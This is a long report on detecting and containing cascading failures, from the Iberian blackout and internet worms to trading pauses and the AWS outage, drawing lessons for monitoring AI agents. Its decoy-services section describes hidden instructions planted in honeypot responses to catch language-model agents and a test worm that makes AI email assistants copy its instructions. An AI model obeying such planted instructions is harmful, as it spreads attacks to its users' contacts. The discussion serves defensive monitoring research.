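| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
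| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the first large disconnection, too soon for anyone in a control room to respond. A system that takes a reading every 4 seconds would have recorded five or six in that time, and at most one between the second and third disconnections.

The two oscillations had different causes, which 4-second data would have obscured. Investigators traced the 0.63 Hz oscillation to power converters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. The 0.2 Hz oscillation was a familiar natural swing of the whole European system that was too weakly damped. REE's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a review by Spain's transmission company, reports that control-centre software using phasor data identified a small 0.2 Hz oscillation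 as early as 10:30.

Detecting the oscillations did not prevent the blackout. Staff in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. A feedback loop caused the collapse. Many generators were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage. When one disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused others to disconnect.

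Voltage had become more variable during the morning, which could have been a sign of critical slowing down or an effect of abrupt changes in renewable output. Much of the Spanish renewable fleet ran in a mode that turned every quick change in output into a change in voltage, so solar and wind plants that followed prices more abruptly would have raised the variance without any loss of stability. Computing the same indicators on the plants' output, the check that Global Tipping Points recommends, could help separate the two explanations.

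The gap between the actual voltage and the level at which generators disconnect was more useful evidence, and measuring it doesn't require satellite timing. The slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) show that this gap was narrow. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts. Many protection settings also differed from the requirements, and some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. If the thresholds on file are wrong, live measurements alone are not enough to calculate the gap. For agents, the corresponding thresholds are timeouts, retry limits and spending caps, and a monitor would need a record of the values in force.

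### Missing and late records

According to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, the panel worked with over 300 gigabytes of data, about 15 times as much as the 2003 investigators collected. The data still had gaps like those in the 2003 data. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) reproduces the panel's caveats. The panel could not establish why some power plants disconnected before the blackout, because their owners reported having no fault recordings. Some data lacked timestamps accurate enough to fix the exact order of events. Some events happened in parts of the grid that the transmission companies could not fully observe, so the panel had to estimate how much generation was lost, and its list of disconnections may be incomplete.

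Rooftop solar was the largest of these hidden areas. Neither the transmission companies nor the local distribution companies monitored most of the small systems. The best evidence came from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Their records showed household systems disconnecting as voltage rose on the main grid. The manufacturers had no responsibility for the grid, yet they had data that the companies running it lacked.

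There were also too few phasor units for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Measurements from outside Spain only partly fill this gap. The US electricity research institute EPRI (2025) reports that a university-run sensor network recorded a sudden frequency change of about 0.05 Hz at 12:30. EPRI lists three possible explanations: a scheduled change in the electricity market, an order to some plants to reduce output, or a disconnection. The frequency record alone is not enough to tell which is correct. Some measuring equipment in Spain also failed when the power did, according to S&P Global. Telemetry from agents would have the same weakness if it ran on the cloud service it was monitoring.

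Other data existed but arrived late. The panel had timely data from Portugal and France, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports significant difficulties in getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. Some was still missing when the panel published its first, purely factual report in October 2025, five months after the blackout. The sequence of events in 2011 took eight hours to reconstruct. Independent researchers had even less data. *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*, by Lara, Kroposki and colleagues, used no official measurements from the grid companies. It relied on two hours of frequency data from phasor units across Europe, and on voltage data from nearby units in Portugal and Italy.

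The panel's recommendations address both kinds of gap. The panel wants more phasor units and other high-resolution instruments to detect oscillations, locate their source and trigger a response in real time. It asks transmission companies to keep their reserves of reactive power visible in real time and to develop indicators that show when the grid is weakened, before anything fails. It also recommends routinely checking every unexpected disconnection, so that engineers find wrong settings before a cascade exposes them.

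The panel recommends a permanent data-exchange framework between transmission companies, distributors and generators, so that an inquiry does not have to wait for new legal negotiations. Joint drills would test whether companies can deliver standardized records within 24 hours of a major event. These measures are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check compliance. Some of the same weaknesses had already contributed to a grid failure in south-east Europe in 2024, and two of the panel's recommendations amend ones made after that failure.

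## Detecting internet worms and routing failures from a few observation points

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout could at least list the companies whose records it needed. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no organization can demand data from all of them, so researchers watch it from outside. Network telescopes record traffic sent to unused addresses, and route collectors record the messages networks exchange about how to reach each address.

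### How long a telescope takes to notice

IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the internet's addressing system, has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. Legitimate traffic seldom goes to unused addresses, so a telescope monitoring them mostly picks up traffic from misconfigured machines, replies to forged addresses, and probes from programs searching for computers to attack. Some of these programs are worms, which copy themselves from one computer to the next. The simplest worms try addresses at random.

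Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, derive how long such a worm goes unnoticed. Suppose a telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses and an infected machine sends r probes a second. Each probe has a chance p of landing in the telescope, so the first hit takes 1/p probes on average. At r probes a second, that means

mean delay = 1/(rp)

chance of at least one hit within t seconds = 1 − (1 − p)^(rt) ≈ 1 − exp(−rpt)

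After the mean delay, the chance of a hit is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes three times as long. For a machine that sends 10 probes a second, the delays are:

| Addresses watched | Share of all addresses | Mean delay | Delay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 1/256 | 26 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 262,144 | 1/16,384 | 27 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 65,536 | 1/65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
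| 256 | 1/16.8 million | 19 days | 58 days |

These delays are for a single machine. A worm's early growth is exponential, at some rate g, and the newest infections have had the least time to hit the telescope. It follows from the equations of Moore and colleagues that the telescope has seen this share of the infected machines:

share seen = rp/(rp + g)

For a worm that doubles every 37 minutes, the largest telescope in the table has detected 99% of infected machines at any moment, a mid-sized one with 65,536 addresses has detected a third, and the smallest has detected 0.2%. These shares stay constant while growth is exponential, so the mid-sized telescope's count also doubles every 37 minutes, an hour behind the true total. A small observation point can therefore measure how fast something is growing even when it badly underestimates the size, provided it detects enough machines to count.

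Counting probes instead of machines works with even less coverage. In clean simulations by Moore and colleagues, total probes at only 256 addresses were enough to fit a worm's growth curve, while counts of infected machines needed about 32,000 addresses. But total probes depend only on the number of machines multiplied by their probe rate, so many slow machines look the same as a few fast ones. Similarly, the owner of a shared service who records only call volume can't tell whether an increase comes from more agents or busier ones.

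### Code Red and Slammer

Network telescopes recorded two large worms in detail. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown) describes a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes one that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. The figure for Slammer's doubling time comes from a companion analysis by CAIDA, the internet-measurement group at the University of California, San Diego.

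| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer, 25 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | Over 359,000 in under 14 hours | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes |
| Doubling time early on | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Probes per machine | About 11 a second | About 4,000 a second |
| Peak probe rate, whole internet | Up to about 4 million a second | Over 55 million a second |

(The peak for Code Red assumes that every infected machine was probing at once. Its doubling time is also uncertain, because growth rates that researchers fitted to the same outbreak imply 23 to 26 minutes.)

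Code Red had to wait for a response from each address before continuing. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet and needed no response, so only the infected machine's internet connection limited its speed. It peaked after about three minutes, and then its own traffic slowed it down. If 75,000 machines had each sent 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second, which was more than the networks could carry.

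Both worms also disrupted the instruments recording them. At 16:30 UTC on 19 July, close to the peak of the Code Red outbreak, a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic to reduce congestion, which cut off the main telescope. The researchers switched to sampled records from the router. These had a gap of about half an hour, and when they resumed, all the machines infected in the meantime appeared at once. The chart therefore shows 7,700 new infections in one minute, although the real rate never went much above 2,000 a minute. Anyone computing the variance of that series would have found an alarming jump caused entirely by the recording system.

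The best record of Slammer came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, but it stopped 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, and the researchers' other data were too coarse to replace it. Mistakes in the worm's random-number generator also meant that each copy cycled through only part of the address space, so many copies could never have probed the telescopes. Moore and colleagues could still estimate the worldwide probe rate, because the copies together covered the whole space fairly evenly, but they could not determine how many machines were infected in the first minutes.

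### Detecting growth instead of volume

Critical slowing down can't provide warning of a worm. Each infected machine infects more than one other from the start, which in the Hawkes model means the system is already unstable when the first copy runs. Any warning has to come from the worm's early growth.

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, designed a detector around this. A simple alarm on the number of probes goes off whenever background traffic surges. A surge seldom keeps growing by the same percentage, though, and a worm in its early stage does. Zou and colleagues model the number of infected machines I from one monitoring interval to the next as

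I(t) = (1 + α) · I(t − 1) − β · I(t − 1)²

In this formula, α is the growth per interval while many machines remain to be infected (not a recovery rate), and the β term slows growth as they run out. A Kalman filter estimates α and β from noisy counts. At each interval, it predicts the next count from its current estimates, compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects the estimates by part of the error. The filter starts once probes have exceeded twice their usual level for three intervals in a row. If the estimate of α then settles at a steady positive value, the detector reports a worm. If the estimate wanders or settles around zero, the surge had another cause.

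Zou and colleagues tested this on simulated worms, monitoring 2²⁰ addresses, or 1/4,096 of the total. For Code Red, they used one-minute intervals and added noise based on real background traffic. In the run they describe, the filter started after 128 minutes, and its estimate had settled by the time the worm had infected between 1% and 2% of vulnerable machines, at 199 to 223 minutes. For Slammer, with one-second intervals, the estimate had settled by the time 1% were infected, after 45 seconds. At the model's growth rates, going from 1% to half of the vulnerable machines would take Code Red another two and a half hours and Slammer about 50 seconds, leaving far less time to contain Slammer.

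The results are promising, but every simulation contained a worm, so they give no false-alarm rate. Zou and colleagues also had no measurements of background traffic for Slammer and reused the noise from Code Red. In addition, observers must choose the monitoring interval before they know how fast the worm is. With five-second intervals, the estimate for Slammer was too high. The proposed remedy is to timestamp every probe and run several filters in parallel at different intervals. This also seems sensible for agents, whose activity ranges from milliseconds to hours.

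The growth rate can also reveal how many machines are at risk. An infected machine that sends r random probes a second finds rN/2³² vulnerable ones, where N is their total number, so

N = 2³² · g/r

For Slammer, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and a rate of 4,000 probes a second per machine give about 88,000 infected machines, close to the count of at least 75,000. The formula is less accurate for Code Red, where a growth rate of 1.8 per hour and 11 probes a second per machine give 195,000 machines, little more than half the number that the telescopes counted. Zou and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their simulation by calculating the probe rate from the count, which gave 6 a second. An accurate estimate of the number of infected machines requires an accurate probe rate, and measuring that rate requires monitors close enough to infected machines to see all their outgoing probes.

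### Worms that do not probe at random

The delay formula assumes that a worm is as likely to probe the telescope as any other address. CodeRedII, a worm unrelated to Code Red that appeared in August 2001, sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address. It sent the rest to addresses numerically close to the infected machine's own, where similar computers were likely to be. A telescope at a distant address therefore takes eight times as long to receive its first probe.

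Spreading the telescope out helps. Abu Rajab, Monrose and Terzis (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of Distributed Worm Monitoring*, modelled a worm that sends a quarter of its probes to random addresses and the rest nearby. They calculated how long different arrangements of monitors would take to detect one infected machine with 99.99% probability, in time steps of 10 probes:

| Arrangement | Addresses watched | Time steps |
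|---|---|---|
| One block | 16.8 million | 940 |
| 512 scattered blocks | 8.4 million | 471 |
| 512 scattered blocks | 16.8 million | 230 |
| Best arrangement with partial knowledge of where vulnerable machines are | Varies | 33 |
| Best arrangement with full knowledge | Varies | 9 |

The delay formula gives about 236 steps for one large block to detect a worm that probes entirely at random, so scattering the same number of addresses makes up for the worm's preference. Knowing where the vulnerable machines are helps even more. Abu Rajab and colleagues inferred their locations from the logs of over 1,600 intrusion-detection systems and found that the 512 most heavily populated blocks belonged to only 130 organizations. It is hard but conceivable to persuade that many organizations to host monitors.

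A worm with a hit list sends nothing to a telescope's unused addresses until it has worked through a prepared list of real targets. A worm that spreads through people's email contacts may never reach a telescope. *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2005) found that scattered monitors are crucial for detecting worms such as Blaster, which tries addresses in sequence.

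Short events are easy to miss too. Some attackers who try to overwhelm a server forge random return addresses, so some of the server's replies can reach a telescope. If the server sends 500 replies a second for one minute, a telescope of 65,536 addresses has a 37% chance of receiving at least one of them.

### What route collectors record

Telescopes record stray traffic, while route collectors record the messages that determine where traffic goes. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to. A neighbour that accepts an announcement adds its own number to the path and passes the announcement on. A network that can no longer reach a block sends a withdrawal. BGP was designed without any check on whether an announcement is true.

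A collector is a computer that connects to other networks as a neighbouring network would, but carries no traffic. Volunteer networks send it their routes, and it archives them. RouteViews, which the University of Oregon runs, began in 1995 and now has more than 40 collectors (Paeps, *The RouteViews Project*, 2026). Most are at internet exchange points, buildings where many networks interconnect. Anyone can use the data for free, whether or not they contribute (APNIC, *All the new things*, 2026). RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs a similar system called RIPE RIS.

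RouteViews publishes its updates in 15-minute files and RIPE RIS in five-minute files, and both also offer live streams. Either interval is short enough to detect many routing failures, because people usually have to fix them. In February 2008, Pakistan's national telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a route to 256 of its addresses, and a larger network passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. YouTube's own announcement covered a block of 1,024 addresses, and routers prefer the route to the smaller block, so traffic for YouTube flowed to Pakistan. According to RIPE NCC's reconstruction from its collectors, the false route appeared at 18:47 UTC, YouTube responded by announcing the same 256-address block at 20:07, and the larger network withdrew the false route at 21:01.

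Detecting that the wrong network was announcing an address block required only a list of which network normally announces each block. Routing data collectors also pick up failures that start outside routing. The Slammer researchers mention that Tim Griffin of AT&T Research plotted routing data from the outbreak and found a substantial disturbance in the connections between networks, even though the worm did not attack routing.

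### The connections that collectors miss

Business arrangements between networks determine which routes reach a collector. A network is a customer of another if it pays that network for internet access, and two networks are peers if they exchange traffic directly, usually without payment. A network announces its customers' routes to everyone, since it earns money by carrying their traffic. It normally announces a route learned from a peer only to its own customers. A link between two peers is therefore visible only to a collector that receives routes from one of the two or from a network that buys access through them.

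In *Anatomy of a Large European IXP* (2012), Ager, Chatzis and colleagues examined traffic records from inside one large European exchange point. They found more active peer links there than researchers had previously known of in the entire internet. Oliveira, Pei and colleagues (2010) compared public routing data with the true connections of a sample of networks. Over time, the public data captured links between customers and providers well, but it missed most of the peer links of some networks, especially large content companies.

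More collectors in the same kinds of places would not close this gap, because the missing links are direct connections between parties that have no reason to tell anyone else about them. These links can carry a lot of traffic. Agents that deal with each other directly, rather than through a large platform, would be hard to see for the same reason, and nobody has a good estimate of how many such agents there are.

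### Who pays, and the state of the instruments in 2026

The largest telescope exists partly by luck. In 1981, amateur radio operators received 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses for experiments and used few of them, and the university in San Diego happened to carry their traffic. IPv4 addresses have since become scarce and valuable, and in 2019 the group that held the block sold a quarter of it to a cloud company. *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, reports that the San Diego telescope has shrunk by 34% in ten years, to 10.9 million addresses, and that one run by Merit, a non-profit network in Michigan, has shrunk by 96%, to 476,000.

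By the delay formula, the San Diego telescope still takes about 39 seconds on average to detect a machine that sends 10 random probes a second. At Merit, the delay has risen from roughly half a minute to 15 minutes. Degen and colleagues found that larger telescopes detected many attacks that smaller ones missed, although the smaller ones detected more per address. They also found that 37% of the sources sent traffic to a block in each of three telescopes within the same hour. The other sources were slower or more selective, so data from a single telescope are incomplete.

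The San Diego instrument has had problems with its data. CAIDA's *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)*, a funding proposal and so likely to stress these problems, reports 166 traffic surges in 2024. During a surge in February 2025, traffic from the United States overwhelmed the recording machines for 23 minutes, and traffic from other countries appeared to fall because the system was dropping it. Researchers who used the data had no measure of these losses. In 2023, some of them noticed unexpected traffic and gaps in the data because the list of unused addresses was out of date. People whose temporary leases on addresses had expired also kept announcing routes to them, which diverted traffic away from the telescope.

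CAIDA has an inexpensive plan for catching such errors. Several companies probe the whole internet on a known schedule, one of them every four hours. If their probes don't appear in part of the telescope, that part is not working. *Lessons Learned from Operating a Large Network Telescope*, a 2025 study by CAIDA and the Technical University of Dresden, used the same technique to find faults in the equipment.

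Most of the money comes from US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants that last a few years. CAIDA describes two decades of intermittent short-term funding. It has three-year grants until September 2028 to improve the telescope's data, build smaller telescopes in many places, and monitor routing in US research networks. NSF's *SCOPE-X Optimizing Merit's Network Telescope for High-Quality Large-Scale Datasets* gives Merit $545,269 from September 2026 to August 2029. RouteViews relies on NSF grants and donations, while RIPE NCC pays for its collectors from its members' fees.

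Funding to build the next generation of instruments is less certain. CAIDA finished a four-year design for new measurement infrastructure in 2025, and its proposal to build part of it was still pending in June 2026 (CAIDA, 2026). CAIDA also reports that archives from both RouteViews and RIPE RIS sometimes contain corrupted records, which can produce misleading results if undetected, and it has written software to find them.

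### Decoy services for agents

For AI agents, the equivalent of an unused internet address is a decoy that no legitimate agent has a reason to contact, such as a useless tool listed in a public directory, a file of fake passwords or an invented colleague in an address book. Any contact is therefore suspicious, and whoever runs the decoy can detect it without access to operators' records.

If a faulty or hijacked agent tried tools at random, the same delay formula would apply. In a directory of 10,000 tools that includes 20 decoys, p is 0.2%, so an agent that tries one tool every five seconds would hit a decoy after 42 minutes on average. If a thousand agents did this at once, the first hit would come after an average of 2.5 seconds.

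Agents, however, choose tools by their descriptions, so they behave more like a worm with a hit list than like Code Red. Telescope builders have already faced a similar problem with IPv6, the newer addressing system. It has 2¹²⁸ addresses, far too many to search at random, so a silent telescope would receive very little traffic. CAIDA therefore advertised a telescope by announcing routes to its addresses, putting them on lists that scanners use, obtaining security certificates for them and setting up honeypots (decoy machines that answer). This telescope captured more unsolicited IPv6 traffic than any previous study had reported.

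Researchers have also tried decoys on language-model agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov set up servers that looked easy to break into and hid instructions in their responses that a language model would probably follow and an ordinary attack script would ignore. They also timed the replies, because people take longer than models to respond. In about three months around the start of 2025, they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts and identified eight as possible AI agents. Attackers use agents far more now, so that proportion is a poor guide to the present. The trial still shows that a decoy can distinguish agents from other visitors by how they respond, which a telescope that sends no replies can't do.

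Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has used a gentler version since March 2025. It serves hidden links to machine-written pages when it suspects a crawler is ignoring a site's rules. People do not see the links, so a visitor that follows several is almost certainly a program.

Where to put decoys depends on how a problem would spread. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a test worm for AI email assistants, a message whose instructions made the assistant copy them into its own emails. Such a worm spreads through contact lists, so a decoy service in a public directory would miss it. A decoy contact in each assistant's address book would receive a copy as soon as an infected assistant emailed everyone in it.

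Attractive decoys cause false alarms. A legitimate agent that explores a directory to see what is available will call some of them, and will do so more often if their descriptions are more convincing. The owner would have to measure the ordinary rate of contact first and then watch for growth, as Zou and colleagues did with background traffic. Decoys also can't detect a retry storm, wherever they are placed, because every call goes to the failing service it was meant for.

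## Time to respond in worms, markets and cloud services

A telescope or a decoy can register a problem within seconds, but that helps only if someone still has time to act. Responding takes three steps, and together they have to fit into the time that remains before the damage is done:

detection time + decision time + action time < time remaining

Detection time runs from the first change in the system to the alarm. Decision time is spent finding out what is wrong and choosing a remedy. Action time lasts until the remedy takes effect, which can be long after someone applies it. In the Iberian blackout, even an instant alarm would have left control-room operators only 22 seconds to decide and act.

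### How long detection takes

An analyst who compares windows of fixed length has to wait for each window to fill. Sequential change detection instead updates the evidence with every reading. Its standard procedure, CuSum, gives each reading x a score:

score = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of reading x in the healthy system, and f₁(x) is its probability after the change. CuSum adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the change raises the average reading by 0.32 standard deviations. A reading x standard deviations above the healthy average then scores about 0.32x − 0.05, so a reading at the old average lowers the total by 0.05 and one at the new average raises it by 0.05.

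The average score after the change is called D, and it measures how much information each reading carries about the change. An alarm line at ln(N) guarantees an average of at least N readings between false alarms. Since the total climbs by D per reading after the change,

average delay ≈ ln(N)/D readings

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, cite a proof that no procedure can do appreciably better when false alarms are rare.

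Because the delay grows with the logarithm of N, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. With D = 0.05 and a reading every 10 milliseconds, one false alarm in 2.8 hours means N is a million, and the delay is 276 readings, or about 2.8 seconds. Allowing only one false alarm a month raises the delay to about 3.9 seconds. Monitoring 1,000 services with no more false alarms in total than from one adds ln(1,000)/D readings, or 1.4 seconds. Weaker evidence has a much larger effect, because halving D doubles the delay.

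The formula assumes that the readings are independent. When they are not, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, score each reading against what the earlier readings predict and replace D with the long-run average of those scores. For the service that recovers in 200 milliseconds, queue readings taken 10 milliseconds apart have a correlation of 0.95. If the service's recovery rate suddenly halves, the average score is only about 0.006 per reading.

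| Average time between false alarms | Readings (N) | Delay, independent readings with D = 0.05 | Delay, halved recovery rate in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 1 million | 2.8 s | 22 s |
| 1 month | 259 million | 3.9 s | 31 s |
| 1 year | 3.2 billion | 4.4 s | 35 s |

The 22-second delay is close to the 23-second window that detects the same change from variance, but that window produced around a hundred false alarms a day, compared with about nine here. These delays are still optimistic because they assume that the change is abrupt and that the analyst knows both f₀ and f₁. When recovery slows gradually, the early readings provide almost no information. If load pushes the service through the last quarter of the distance to the threshold in ten seconds, an alarm based on slowing recovery would probably come too late to be useful.

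An average delay can also understate the damage from the slowest detections. Halme and Koivunen point out that when a change sets off a cascade, for instance in a power grid or communication network, the damage may grow exponentially with the delay rather than linearly. The best procedure in that case is a version of CuSum that adds a small constant to the total at every reading.

### When the remedy is slow

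Ecologists have studied how much warning different remedies need. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) simulates a lake fishery in which a large predatory fish eats a smaller species, which in turn eats the predator's young. Either species can dominate. Angling can tip the lake towards the smaller fish, and so can building on the shore, which removes the fallen trees where young predators hide.

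According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch could still prevent overfishing from permanently changing a lake ten years after the shift had begun, because anglers can stop quickly. Where construction was the cause, habitat restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift, because trees take decades to grow. Large increases in the indicators appeared only once the shift was under way, which left enough time to reduce fishing but was far too late to restore the habitat.

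Biggs and colleagues suggest that researchers define critical levels of an indicator at which managers must act, instead of looking for changes in the indicator. This would save the time spent deciding whether a rise is real, but it would help little when the remedy itself takes 45 years.

In *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, Contamin and Ellison (2009) simulated a lake that phosphorus can turn from clear to murky. Shutting off industrial discharge stopped its phosphorus from entering the lake, but phosphorus from farming kept washing in from the soil long after farmers stopped adding more. Even with rapid and intensive management, an indicator had to give at least 20 years' warning to keep the chance of a shift below 5%, and the warning needed grew exponentially as intervention slowed.

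In an ecosystem of AI agents, a cap on new calls takes effect quickly, but tasks already in queues continue to arrive. Replacing a faulty model version is slower if hundreds of operators must each test and install the new one. An operator can measure these delays in a drill and then judge whether an indicator's warning would come early enough.

### Containing a worm

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) calculated how quickly defenders must react to contain a worm. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 random probes a second from each infected machine. The reaction time in their model covers detecting an infection, telling everyone about it and starting to block it. They counted the worm as contained if, with 95% certainty, it infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

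A blacklist, which blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected, contained the worm if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. A content filter, which blocks any message that matches the worm's code, contained it with a reaction time of up to two hours.

The blacklist has a 20-minute limit because an infected machine sending 10 probes a second takes about that long, on average, to find its first victim. With a reaction time of 10 minutes, the machine infects 0.5 other machines on average before the blacklist stops it, so the outbreak dies out. In the Hawkes model, a reaction time under 20 minutes keeps the branching ratio below 1. The filter can act later because detecting one copy of the worm is enough to block all the others. An AI-based worm that reworded its message for each recipient could remove this advantage, since each new wording would need its own filter.

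Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If a worm sends 1,000 probes a second, a content filter must be in place within about two minutes to contain it. The number of infected machines would double roughly every eight seconds, about as fast as it did with Slammer. People cannot organize a response across many companies in two minutes, so Moore and colleagues concluded that containment has to be automatic. After Code Red, most owners of infected machines took sixteen days to fix the underlying flaw.

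A quick reaction also achieves little if the worm can spread along routes without filters. Moore and colleagues placed filters in different parts of a map of the internet and kept the two-hour reaction time. With filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks, the worm could still infect over a quarter of vulnerable machines. With filters at the 40 largest internet providers, it infected under 5%, because those providers carry traffic between almost all the other networks. A worm that sent 100 probes a second infected at least 18% even with filters at the 100 largest providers, however fast the providers reacted, because it spread through the roughly 0.3% of routes between networks that stayed open.

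For agents, this suggests putting brakes at the services and platforms that carry the most calls before trying to get every operator to take part. But agents that communicate directly with each other would bypass those brakes.

### Trading pauses

Exchanges have the longest experience with automatic brakes. The E-mini's brake, called Stop Logic, guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If the waiting stop orders would move the price too far, the exchange pauses trading for a few seconds but still accepts new orders.

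*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by the head of the company that runs the exchange, describes how this worked on 6 May 2010. The E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the last 6 of those points took 5 milliseconds. Trading then paused for five seconds. It resumed 0.75 points higher, and within three minutes the price had risen by more than 40 points.

Stop Logic can act in so little time because it checks a fixed rule against orders the exchange already holds, so detection and decision take almost no time. It doesn't have to detect a loss of stability. A limit on queue length would work similarly for a shared service, since a single reading can trigger it.

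The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, but this was one event, and nobody can know how the price would have moved without the pause. Recovery was also incomplete, since the trade association FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. The program that had been selling since 2:32 continued until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but prices were rising by then. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

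Brakes can do harm when only some venues apply them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares that afternoon, and Donohue believes that orders then moved to exchanges with fewer buyers and no similar brake, which pushed prices down further. The times he gives support this for two of his three examples. The New York exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10, and each reached its lowest price (one cent for Accenture) more than a minute later. But 3M hit its low at 2:45:47, almost five minutes before New York slowed trading in it, so the brake can't have caused that fall.

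A trading pause can also fail because its threshold is too high. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, but the market-wide pauses were not triggered because the lowest threshold at that time of day was 20%. In June 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a five-minute pause, binding on every exchange, for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price, began replacing these pauses in 2013.

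These later limits have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, the bands set off more than a thousand trading halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, and traders complained that the halts made the funds harder to value. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the market twice in four trading days. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the next limit locked them in.

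### Rate limits on software

A rate limit caps how many requests a program may send or a service will accept. Moore and colleagues discuss one that restricts how quickly each computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had it, a worm would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. The worm would still spread exponentially, but defenders who had two minutes to respond would instead have up to 20.

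A limit on requests can end a retry storm completely. Turning away about one request in six would have been enough to drain the simulated server's full queue. However, some of those requests would be urgent, and a limit that triggers on a harmless burst turns them away unnecessarily. Agents might also treat a refusal as a failure and retry at once, adding to the load the limit is meant to reduce.

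Limits also affect the data. A service that accepts at most 8 requests a second will record a steady 8 a second once demand exceeds that limit, however fast demand is growing. Its owner therefore needs to record refused requests as well as accepted ones, and the times when the limit was active. Without those times, an analyst could mistake the effect of the limit for a change in stability.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

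Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. Customers and other AWS services find the company's DynamoDB database through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One program regularly writes plans that list the database's current addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two of those copies.

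One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in the region and left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair.

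| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS problem |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages servers becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting that system |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system has regained contact with all its servers |
| 5:30 a.m. | Connection errors begin at some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers |
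| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the load-balancer problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the load balancers' automatic failover |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends |

Critical slowing down could not have warned of the first failure, because the system did not gradually lose stability beforehand. The delays in the slow copy were a clue, but delay alone was harmless. A record of each plan's age when a program applied it would have been more useful, and a second check at that moment could have blocked the old plan. AWS's teams began investigating immediately, so detection took almost no time. Finding the cause took 50 minutes, and restoring the addresses took another 1 hour and 47 minutes.

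The second failure resembled a retry storm. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and must renew it regularly. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the system tried to renew them all, the work took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. After they limited incoming work and restarted machines to clear the queues, the system recovered in 74 minutes. But the limits caused many customers' requests for new servers to fail, and AWS did not begin relaxing them until 11:23 a.m.

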